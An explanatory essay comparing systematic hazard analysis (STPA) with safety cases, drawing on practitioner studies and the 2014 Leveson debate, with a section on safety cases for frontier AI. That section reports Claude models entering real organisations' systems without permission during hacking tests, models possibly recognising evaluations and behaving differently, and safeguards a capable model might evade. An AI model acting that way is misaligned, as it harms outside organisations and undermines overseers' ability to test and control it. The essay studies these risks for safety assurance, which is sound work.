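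Habli and colleagues describe two later attempts to study the question more rigorously. In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined whether assurance cases "work". They took seven claims from the literature, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information and allocate responsibility better, and offer an efficient route to certification. Their evidence was published papers, few of them systematic studies, and interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

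Claims such as "a safety case organises information better" are hard to test because they leave out whom it helps and what the alternative is. In 2020 M. S. Graydon turned them into more specific hypotheses, each stating that one form of argument gives a particular person more of a particular benefit than some alternative. For example, a researcher could test whether regulators find missing evidence faster with a GSN diagram than with a written report, perhaps with only twenty regulators in one afternoon.

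Habli and colleagues welcome the hypotheses but object that the hypotheses leave out the system and its context. A diagram might help a lot with a new kind of aircraft but hardly at all with a well-understood brake. They also think that the hypotheses do not together explain how a safety case changes what engineers do. This criticism is fair, although researchers can run small experiments before they have a complete theory.

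Tests are just as scarce for techniques that calculate how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA and found that inventors usually demonstrated their technique on one example where it gave a plausible answer. For nine of the twelve, Graydon and Holloway produced an example where the answer was implausible. This does not count against safety cases that don't use such calculations, but it shows that a method can easily look sound when its inventor chooses the example. The same caution applies to many demonstrations of STPA.

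### What practitioners say

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people to an interview. Nine agreed, including developers, safety analysts, researchers and two assessors from a US certifying agency. Seven said that the structure of a safety argument helped developers and assessors communicate. Three said that writing one made developers think more rigorously about safety. One analyst said that trying to write down an argument made them realise it depended on an assumption for which there might be no evidence.

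The participants rated the importance of both benefits at an average of 3.86 on a scale from one to five. They rated the difficulty of reading and navigating large safety cases as the biggest challenge. They also worried that manufacturers have enough freedom to leave things out because of confirmation bias or a conflict of interest.

A larger study, *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024), reports interviews with 19 people who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Twelve said they or their organisations wrote assurance cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract, and the same number mentioned setting out the argument in an organised way. Only six had used an assessment of confidence in a case to help decide whether to deploy a system. Informing that decision is supposed to be the main purpose of a safety case,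 so this finding is awkward for defenders of safety cases.

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees said that assessing confidence had helped at least one of their projects, and three said that it had harmed one. Diemert and colleagues recruited them through their own professional networks, and many had spent years on this work. The sample was therefore unlikely to include people who had given up on assurance cases or whose companies had never adopted them. The FAA's volunteers may have favoured STPA for a similar reason.

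The interviews are more useful for explaining how a safety case might work than for measuring whether it does. Researchers could observe on a real project whether writing down an assumption prompts an engineer to look for evidence. They could note each assumption the engineer questions, check whether anyone then runs a test or changes the design, and compare the project with one that keeps only a hazard log. This would take months instead of the decades that waiting for accidents could take.

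### The comparison nobody has paid for

Habli and colleagues outlined a study of this kind in 2021. They begin from the observation that a safety case must have some effect on a project, if only because it uses up money that could have paid for other safety work. They therefore want to know whether it does better than the alternatives. Their example is software for an aircraft, and they propose comparing three ways of justifying it:

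- a safety case with an explicit argument in GSN, which the engineers maintain in a commercial software tool;
- a detailed hazard log showing that every risk is low or tolerable;
- the records that DO-178C requires, including a summary in ordinary prose of what the developers did.

Only the first contains an explicit argument. During development, the researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers had come to understand and control how software failures contribute to hazards. Then, over five years of operation, they would review safety reports and count the events the software caused.

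The proposal contrasts the wheel braking software of an ordinary piloted airliner with software that steers an unmanned aircraft along taxiways by itself. Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer, more rigorous argument might make very little difference to the brakes but reduce the number of events with the taxiing software. The idea comes from earlier British military guidance, which called for more extensive arguments and evidence when both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar. Habli and colleagues add that too much rigour could do harm, for instance if mathematical notation made it harder for people to communicate and hid the doubts that are hardest to formalise.

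If the suggestion is correct, both sides of the dispute could be right about different systems. Leveson's preference for established rules would make sense for the brakes, and the defenders' demand for explicit reasons would make sense for the taxiing software.

Cost is the main obstacle to such studies. Justifying one system's safety is already expensive, and Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay to do it twice. They are also unsure whether industry would fund the research. Companies also keep their safety records confidential, and no two projects have the same staff, customers and deadlines. Researchers would need years of help from working engineers, users and regulators.

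A rough calculation shows how large the study would have to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of projects at the usual 5% significance level, the number of projects in each group must be about

7.84 × (*x* + *y*) / (*x* − *y*)²

where *x* and *y* are the average numbers of events per project in the two groups. Suppose that projects with only a hazard log have 10 software-related events in five years, and projects with a safety case have seven. Each group then needs about 15 projects, or 45 for all three methods. If the researchers counted accidents instead, and these were a hundred times rarer, each group would need nearly 1,500. Even these numbers assume that the projects are otherwise alike. The decision to count safety events instead of accidents is therefore sensible, although it leaves open whether fewer minor events mean fewer disasters.

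The three methods also overlap. A good safety case relies on a hazard log, and an airliner's software normally has to satisfy DO-178C even if its makers also write a safety case. A more realistic study would compare projects that only meet the standard with projects that meet it and also write a safety case. The proposal also doesn't specify how the teams should look for hazards. If the safety case team used STPA and the hazard log team used fault trees, nobody could tell whether the argument or the analysis had caused a difference in results.

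A trial would solve that problem if it compared four groups of teams, using fault trees alone, fault trees with an argument, STPA alone, and STPA with an argument. If the teams worked on designs with known flaws, as in the trial suggested earlier for review teams, the results would come in weeks instead of years. If the argument helped the fault tree teams but not the STPA teams, Leveson would have good evidence that a better analysis makes the argument unnecessary. If it helped both, its defenders would have evidence that it adds something even to a better analysis.

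Habli and colleagues expected that researchers would more often have to settle for observing single projects. Surveys have remained easier still, and Diemert and colleagues list five earlier studies of practitioners and assurance cases, published between 2008 and 2022, with nine to 52 participants each. All five used interviews or questionnaires, so none measured what happened to the systems in service. Diemert and colleagues explain that real assurance cases often contain trade secrets and descriptions of remaining risks, which companies do not want to make public.

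## Hazard analysis and safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models. Most companies keep their safety cases private, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes long arguments about the dangers of its products. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, with some passages removed, and covers Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable model that Anthropic's staff use but the public cannot.

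In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* that developers use safety cases to justify each decision to deploy an advanced model, and described four kinds of argument. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth argument, for models too capable for people to judge, could rely on advice from other AI systems that people already trusted. Later that year, Buhl and colleagues explained in *Safety cases for frontier AI* how companies could use safety cases in their own decisions and how governments could use them in regulation.

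Anthropic tried the idea in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might be misaligned (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and whether this could contribute to a catastrophe. They put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic still rated it "very low" in February 2026 but raised the rating to "low" in August. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

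### The search behind the argument

By 2025 the leading developers also had safety frameworks, documents that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and say what protections the company will apply when a model reaches them. In September of that year, Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method of finding hazards. A safety case inherits this gap, because it will contain no claim about a hazard that nobody identified.

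Mylius writes that without a systematic method, high assurance in the resulting safety case is "impossible". That is too strong, since good experts without such a method may find more than a mediocre team using STPA. But the developer would struggle to show outsiders why they should expect the experts' list to be complete. As a trial, Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of an AI safety case and found human, organisational and technical causes of harm that the outline did not address, although the hazards themselves came from a ready-made list.

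The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For the most capable models, the code requires a structured process for identifying risks, in which developers must consider what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also write scenarios for each risk identified.

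Under the code, developers must also produce something close to a safety case. They must set criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for concluding that the risks are acceptable. They must state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which means listing some of its defeaters. The code doesn't prescribe STPA or any other named method of finding hazards, so the AI Office has to judge whether a developer's process was good enough, much as a British regulator does with an oil platform.

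The companies' frameworks have moved in the same direction, though unevenly. Google DeepMind's original 2024 framework already worked backwards from severe harm. The company identified the main foreseeable paths to the harm and then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow them, which resembles the search for minimal cut sets in a fault tree. Both methods start from a harm that someone has already thought of. The third version, from September 2025, added systematic risk identification and explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, in terms very similar to the EU code's. It also extended the company's safety case reviews to some models that only its own staff use.

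The framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Measurability is a sensible requirement for a threshold but an odd one for a list of hazards. No railway would leave a hazard out of its log because it was hard to measure. OpenAI reduces the problem by keeping a separate list of research topics, which includes models that deliberately hide their abilities.

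Anthropic has changed the most. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August report includes the explicit claim that "Threat modeling is sufficient". Threat modelling means working out how a model could cause a catastrophe. Rushby wanted safety arguments to include a claim of this kind about the search for hazards. However, it takes up only about two of the report's 186 pages, compared with nine for the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm unnoticed and twelve for the claim that they have no severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic.

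Anthropic has weakened the link between its safety argument and its decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that the third version of the company's scaling policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility, but it also makes it easier for the company to carry on after a worrying report.

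### What STPA can analyse

Several researchers had suggested STPA for AI before Mylius did. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applied Leveson's lessons to AI. He argued that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, because harm also depends on who uses the system, whom it affects and which institutions surround it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested STPA on three case studies involving linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model. They found that its main concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations. One benefit was that analysts could trace each harm to the people who could prevent it. Ayvali (2025) extended the analysis to how a company develops its models.

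These studies are demonstrations by people who favour the method, and Mylius describes the systems in Rismani and colleagues' case studies as narrow. The recent break-ins are a better guide to what STPA could do for a frontier developer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems without permission during hacking tests built by the same outside company. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected the models to the real internet. They also ran without the safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

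An STPA of these tests, sketched here as an original illustration, would not need a theory of how a language model works. The control structure would include the outside company, Anthropic's staff, the model and the network. The command "start the test" is unsafe if the network is open while the safeguards are off. Staff could still give the command if they believed the network was closed and had no signal that it was open. That seems to be what happened, since one of the incidents dates from January 2026 and Anthropic did not disclose any of them until 30 July. The safety constraint is that nobody starts a test with the safeguards off until someone has tried to reach the outside world from inside the test environment and failed. This check would take almost no effort.

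Another example is a classifier, a program that screens users' requests or a model's answers, in this case to stop people from getting help with weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. An analyst who drew the classifier as a control would also have to draw its feedback and ask who would find out if it stopped working.

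Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how hard it is to know that a list is complete, even when the hazard has already occurred. The company first scanned about 141,000 test records in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. The AI agent running the search had missed some relevant records. Staff noticed this in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

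That result is fairly reassuring. If the second search could detect only half of such incidents, it would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. But Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search, so the search may be better at finding them than at finding unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

### What resists it

A check on the network would have prevented all four break-ins, but it would not have addressed how the models behaved once they were online. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. According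 to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic had earlier written to Congress that the misconfiguration was the best explanation, and later backed away from the letter.

The model acquired its motivated reasoning in training, so no written requirement explains it. When the software on the Mars Polar Lander did something its designers had not wanted, an engineer could read the requirements and see why. An analyst can write the constraint "the model does not enter other people's systems", but Anthropic cannot build it into the code as a software engineer could for a conventional program. It can only train the model towards the constraint, test whether the training worked, and put barriers around the model in case it did not.

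The tests are also hard to interpret. The August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently when it is not being tested. STPA can prompt an analyst to list this as a reason feedback might be misleading, but it does not provide a way to correct it.

The table of unsafe control actions also becomes unwieldy. An analyst can consider each of a train door controller's few commands, but an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs can do almost anything a computer can do. Analysts can instead list the channels through which the agent acts, such as the network, the file store and the company's code, and ask when its use of each would be dangerous. This is coarser than the analysis of the door, and it will miss harm done through a channel that the agent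 is supposed to use, such as bad advice given to a researcher in a chat window.

Finally, the hazards change when the model changes. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which SiliconANGLE describes as the first model able to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. Anthropic's earlier models could not do this, so analysts could reasonably have ranked that danger low in a hazard log a month earlier. Aircraft designers must also repeat their analysis when they modify an aircraft, but they know what they have modified, whereas AI developers find out what a larger model can do after they train it. The August report warns that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Mylius suggests using STPA to decide which capabilities need a threshold, because a loss scenario often depends on the model having a particular capability.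 This would help with scenarios that analysts can already imagine for a more capable model.

### METR tests the argument

The misalignment section of the August report is structured as a safety argument, with eight numbered claims, some of which have subclaims. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can help catch errors, but a model with hidden aims would have a strong reason to approve the assessment, so approval is weak evidence that a model has no such aims.

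METR gave an outside opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

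Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that the public version leaves out, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

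It matters a great deal which part of the argument persuaded them. The probability of a catastrophe is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(M) × P(C | M) × P(F | M and C)

where M means that the model has dangerous aims, C that it is capable of causing a catastrophe if nothing stops it, and F that the safeguards fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that these probabilities are 10%, 1% and 50%. Then

P(catastrophe) = 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005

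or one in 2,000. Now suppose that the next model is much more capable and the second probability rises to 50%. The result is

P(catastrophe) = 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025

or one in 40, although the training and the safeguards are as good as before. In practice the third probability would probably rise too, since a more capable model is better at evading safeguards. An argument that rests on limited capability can be perfectly sound and still expire with the next release.

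The reviewers' doubt about detection is more damaging. If Anthropic would have reported a low risk whether or not the risk was low, the report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is barely evidence that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues did not claim this, but they agreed with the conclusion more than with the argument for it, as METR had before.

### Search, evidence or reasoning

The earlier review, which METR (2026) published in May, is more useful for locating the faults. It covers a section of Anthropic's February report which argued that models automating research and development posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR agreed with this conclusion too, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated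 a major field.

Most of the faults METR found were in the evidence. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but it had asked too few people and the answer options were too coarse. METR's research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

One fault was in the search for hazards. The argument covered what would happen if models fully automated AI research, but omitted the possibility that they could speed it up to a dangerous degree well before then. Better survey data would not have revealed this omission. A systematic analysis might have, but METR found it just by reading the written argument.

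Anthropic's August report updated the threshold for this risk to a doubling of the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to contribute. The new threshold covers the missing case, whether or not METR's criticism prompted the change. Anthropic said that its models had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

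In the misalignment section, too, the main weakness METR identified was in the evidence. Anthropic could not show that its models were free of dangerous aims, and a better list of hazards would not have supplied that proof. The list could still be incomplete, because reviewers who work only from a company's own report can find gaps in its text, like the one in February, but cannot easily discover a misconfigured network or a classifier that has stopped screening.

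A record without incidents is weak evidence of safety unless somebody has been looking for them, as the January break-in shows. The break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not find it until August. In the meantime, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by that model and agreed that the risk was very low, partly because several weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. The break-in does not contradict what METR wrote, because it happened in a test and not in public use.

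### Evidence that outsiders can see

Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, thinks that checking safety cases is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should spend less time testing a company's argument and more time forming their own hypotheses, gathering evidence and publishing it, as scientists do.

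This is a fair description of the field, but METR's reviews suggest that written arguments are already useful. METR could point to specific mistakes, such as the miscounted survey answer and the missing route to catastrophe, because Anthropic had written down its reasoning. Cotra's approach would do more about the larger problem, that nobody yet has good evidence about what the models would do if they were more capable. METR has also started to collect evidence across the industry. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

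Cotra wants investigators to publish enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, but companies have commercial reasons to prevent this. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. Offshore operators and nuclear licensees also keep secrets from the public, but they must show them to a regulator that can refuse permission to operate. METR has no such power and sees only what Anthropic agrees to share.

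## Where the two approaches conflict

Control over what an assessor sees is a problem in older industries as well as in AI. It is one of the few matters on which hazard analysis and safety cases conflict. The two could be rivals in four ways:

- Content: a document that holds one has no room for the other.
- Order of work: only one of them can guide the design.
- Submission: the developer chooses what to show the assessor under one approach but not under the other.
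- Budget: time and money spent on one are no longer available for the other.

All of these came up in the 2014 mailing list exchange in which Leveson argued with White, Ladkin, Chambers and others.

### The 2014 exchange

On 31 January, Leveson wrote that many government employees, company lawyers and engineers had called her because of her paper against safety cases. She said some of the American companies promoting safety cases wanted to avoid the hazard analysis and other procedures that their industries required. According to her, they expected to write whatever they liked in a safety case, save time and money, and use any design features they wanted.

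Tracy White, who communicated with a regulator mainly through the safety case, was "slightly confused and a little perturbed". White could not see how a safety case would leave out a claim that the developers had analysed the hazards rigorously.

Both could be right, because White was describing what a competent safety case contains, while Leveson was describing companies that hoped to submit one without a hazard analysis. Those companies would succeed only if the regulator stopped requiring hazard analysis and then accepted a case without it. Leveson presented this as her personal experience, and people who dislike safety cases are more likely than satisfied users to call a well-known critic. The calls are therefore fair evidence that some companies had this motive, but poor evidence of how many did.

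Les Chambers was puzzled too. The European standards for the underground railway project prescribed the engineering process in detail and also required a safety case. Chambers wrote one that described what the team had planned to do, what it had done and where the evidence was. Most of the detail stayed in the hazard log. The rail authority assigned some of the hazards and set the level of risk it would tolerate.

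Leveson replied that everyone writes a final report, and that it needs no special name or argument. She was objecting to safety cases in "goal-oriented" regulation, where the authority sets a goal and the company decides how to reach it.

Leveson's answer shows a difference between her two questioners, White and Chambers. Earlier in the exchange, White had complained that people used to prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without ever explaining why those tasks were suitable or sufficient. Chambers's document, as described, was close to that. Matthew Squair, who had come to doubt the value of safety cases, distinguished between reporting what engineers found and did and giving reasons to think the system is safe. By that distinction, Chambers had mostly written a report, so Leveson did not object to it. She disagreed with White, who also wanted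 the reasons.

### What counts as a safety case

Leveson thought the term had carried a specific meaning for decades, and offered the first 15 references she found on Google. Ladkin answered with a list of definitions that do not match.

*Meanings of "safety case" that Ladkin compared*

| Source | What a safety case is |
|---|---|
| British offshore regulations, 2005 | A document about an oil or gas installation, with contents specified by law |
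| British railway regulations, 2003 | A document about a railway, with different contents specified by law |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation | A set of documents about a site's radiological hazards and the measures against them |
| EN 50129, a European railway standard, 2003 | A written demonstration that a product meets its safety requirements |
| UK Ministry of Defence | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use and environment |
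| Ladkin | A rigorous argument that a system is acceptably safe, in documents that include all the evidence |

The same accident record can count for or against safety cases, depending on how "safety case" is defined. Leveson argued that the industries with the best accident records, such as civil aviation, do not use safety cases. Ladkin counts the documents that aircraft makers submit to the FAA as safety cases, and thinks they are pretty good overall, though perhaps poor on software. By that definition, civil aviation's record counts in favor of safety cases.

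Ladkin's definition is too wide for this comparison. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) describes industries where engineers follow an established process and keep the results, but nobody writes down why those results make the particular system safe. Some researchers call this an "implicit safety case", which the paper describes as self-contradictory. If unwritten reasons count, nearly every approved aircraft has a safety case, leaving nothing to compare safety cases with.

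Researchers still do not agree on what "safety case" means. Habli and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Patrick Graydon of NASA, *The Many Conflicting Visions of "Safety Case"*, for the range of interpretations and expected benefits. They ask whether one document can provide all those benefits at once, and whether different schools of thought recommend incompatible things. The boundary with hazard analysis is also uncertain. If engineers simulate a hazard, some people would call the simulation part of the safety case and others an input to it.

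Ricque (2014), in *Fwd*, a continuation of the same exchange, pointed out that "prescription" is just as ambiguous. Leveson meant prescribed tasks and methods, but in some industries the word means choosing components from an approved list so that engineers need to spend less time on safety. For the train door, one rule might require a hazard analysis and another might require one of four listed interlocks. An inspector can check the interlock in minutes, but needs to understand the whole door to judge whether the hazard analysis was done well.

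Rae (2014), in *Fwd*, reduced the dispute to six concerns and noted how much most of them depend on the kind of safety case. Rae thought one concern would apply to every kind and called it the scientific disagreement. That concern was that an explicit argument might increase confirmation bias and so make a good review harder. The others included neglect of good design, weak review and the influence of an industry's culture.

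### One document can hold both

Current standards show that the two approaches do not conflict in content. EN 50129, which covers electronic systems for railway signalling, requires engineers to keep a hazard log throughout a project. It also requires a safety case with six parts: a system definition, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical safety report, related safety cases and a conclusion. The safety management report covers the work on hazards, and the technical safety report explains why the design is safe.

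ISO 26262, for electronics in road vehicles, requires developers to analyse hazards while the design is still a concept and to produce a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, stresses that results from the safety work are not enough without an argument showing how each one helps to remove unreasonable risk.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is built around the safety case. Developers must identify hazards and assess the risks, but they choose the method of hazard analysis. The standard gives them long lists of topics and pitfalls to consider. *Assurance Cases with AdvoCATE* (2024), a set of NASA slides, lists both car standards among the uses of safety cases, along with American approvals of infusion pumps and unmanned aircraft.

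Defenders of safety cases had already accepted more than one kind of reasoning. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, distinguish three ways to justify a system: by claims about its behaviour, by compliance with accepted standards, and by investigating known vulnerabilities. A case for the train door could combine a claim that the door stays shut on a sliding train, compliance with a standard for the lock, and an examination of what ice does to the sensors.

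A combined document can still fail to suit anyone. Wilson and colleagues observed that the people who write, review and use a safety case often want conflicting things from it. A maintenance team may need every entry in the hazard log, while the director who has to open the railway may need only ten pages. Chambers dealt with this by keeping the log separate and referring to it.

### Which one guides the design

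Hazard analysis has to come first in one respect, because nobody can argue that a design controls a hazard nobody has found. But the argument can also show that more analysis is needed. In the train door example, hazard analysis led the engineers to add a radar, and a reviewer's question about the argument then led them to change how the controller treats a missing signal.

Each project decides when to start its hazard analysis and its safety case, and either can start too late to influence the design. For *The Many Faces of Safety Cases*, Stålhane and Myklebust (2023) interviewed 17 companies, mostly Norwegian and Swedish, about decisions such as when to start the safety case and what inputs it needs.

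Numerical targets are a more serious threat to good design. Rae warned that a purely goal-based approach can turn effort away from design and towards calculation. Suppose a regulator allows one departure in ten billion with an open door, and the team's fault tree gives one in a million. The team could redesign the door, or it could decide that the two sets of sensors fail independently after all, which would improve the result by a factor of ten thousand without changing the door. Giving hazard analysis priority over the safety argument would not help, because the better number cited in the argument would come from the fault tree, which is part of the hazard analysis.

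### Who chooses the evidence

Leveson's objection is strongest when it concerns submission. Under the American military standard, she wrote, a company must follow specific procedures, and "the applicant does not get to determine what type of argument they make". Under the offshore regimes in Britain and Australia, by contrast, Wilkinson explains that the law sets some rules about what a safety case must contain but leaves the arguments to the operator, subject to the regulator's scrutiny.

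According to *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019), developers of autonomous vehicles have based their safety arguments on road tests, simulation, mathematical proof, a record of earlier use, and compliance with a standard written for ordinary vehicles. Kane and colleagues had seen both credible and faulty attempts at such arguments.

Freedom to choose among such methods can weaken evidence even if every item is genuine. Suppose there are five kinds of test, and an unsafe train door would pass each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. If the assessor names one test in advance, an unsafe door has a 30% chance of passing. If the developer runs all five and submits only a favourable result, the chance of having one to submit is

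1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A safe door that passes each test 95% of the time would almost always have at least one pass too, so the likelihood ratio falls from about 3.2 to 1.2 and the assessor learns very little.

A regulator can prevent this without giving up safety cases by agreeing on the tests with the developer beforehand and requiring the developer to report every result. White's and Leveson's positions are both compatible with such a rule, although it would not fully satisfy Leveson. Leveson (2014) said in *Fwd* that her main concern was that engineers lack the techniques to tell whether a design has achieved its goals, and that review cannot make up for inadequate analysis.

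Her example was a new goal-based standard for air traffic control. Agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and checked it, but she found the supporting analysis "dangerously incomplete", with invented probabilities, especially for human behaviour. Her team easily found important cases it had missed. This is good evidence that many expert reviewers can approve a poor analysis. But the analysts had used fault trees, along with event trees, a method that works forwards from an initial event to its possible outcomes. The military standard she preferred leaves the choice of method to the developer, so it could have allowed the same analysis.

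Prescriptive regulation also leaves some freedom, because rules cannot cover everything. Goodloe, in *Assurance of Conventional and Machine Learning Systems*, notes that the FAA gives the maker of a large aircraft more than 1,500 safety criteria, but the company may still argue in its own way that the aircraft is safe. Ladkin writes that for familiar equipment, a manufacturer more or less has to supply what earlier applicants supplied. For something new, such as the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, it negotiates the goal with the regulator and can choose what evidence to offer. The regulator modified the requirements after 787 batteries caught fire.

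Developers thus have the most freedom when the technology is new, which is also when assessors have the least experience to draw on in judging the evidence. Prescribing the evidence would be safest in those cases, but nobody yet knows what evidence to require.

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* reviews safety cases in six British industries and suggests that hospitals use them to set out their risks rather than to show a regulator that the risks are acceptable. Hospitals would then have less reason to select favourable evidence, but the regulator would lose the chance to reject the case.

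### Whether anyone can check it

Leveson doubts that regulators could find enough people to evaluate every kind of argument a company might submit, especially on US government salaries. She wrote that she knew few people who could do the job well and that she was not one of them. A European regulator had told her that the systems in his industry were too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer.

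She also gave figures for offshore oil. Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. Norway had about 100 people for 105 installations, all with a master's degree or equivalent training. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58, and would have needed more than 3,300 to match Norway's ratio. The gap is still very large, though probably smaller in practice because many platforms in the Gulf of Mexico are small and have no permanent crew.

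Wilkinson thought that British and Australian regulators had higher status and better pay than American ones, at least in the past. Habli and colleagues cite a 2008 article by Kelly on the imbalance in skills between those who develop safety cases and those who assess them. So defenders of safety cases recognise the problem even in countries that have used them for decades.

Leveson concludes that prescription needs fewer staff. This is true of rules about components, because an inspector can compare a valve with a drawing. But the prescription she recommends would save much less labor, since judging an STPA also takes expertise, and 60 people could not do it for 3,500 installations either. The American offshore rules were mostly prescriptive when the Deepwater Horizon exploded, so a shortage of inspectors can undermine either approach.

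Chambers expected less of regulators, arguing that they rarely find subtle flaws in any system and should therefore concentrate on gross departures from good practice. Chambers's examples included road tunnels that opened before anyone had finished testing the safety systems. An assessor can check whether tests are finished without following a difficult argument. But that check would not reveal the problem with the sliding train, which had passed every test on dry rails.

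### What the argument costs

A company with a fixed budget has to divide its money and effort, which Habli and colleagues call "safety energy", between the safety case and other safety work. The companies Leveson described hoped to avoid the cost of the hazard analysis altogether.

The more work a safety case adds, the more it competes with hazard analysis. Chambers's document took little effort compared with a three-year project for 50 people, because it mostly pointed to work already in the log. A full argument takes more effort. Suppose it takes ten weeks, and a team searching for hazards during those ten weeks would find three new loss scenarios, as in the earlier example of two teams. The argument is worth the time only if writing and reviewing it reveals problems at least as serious, or prevents somebody from approving a system that is not ready.

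No study has made this comparison on real projects, so neither side can say which use of the ten weeks is usually better. Leveson traced the interest in performance-based rules to the Reagan administration and suggested that industry pressure explains it. Wilkinson rejects that explanation. He says that the British offshore regime followed from Cullen's inquiry and that complying with it was neither cheap nor easy. His reply answers the suspicion about motives in Britain, but it also confirms that compliance costs a substantial amount of money.

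### Fixing the argument in advance

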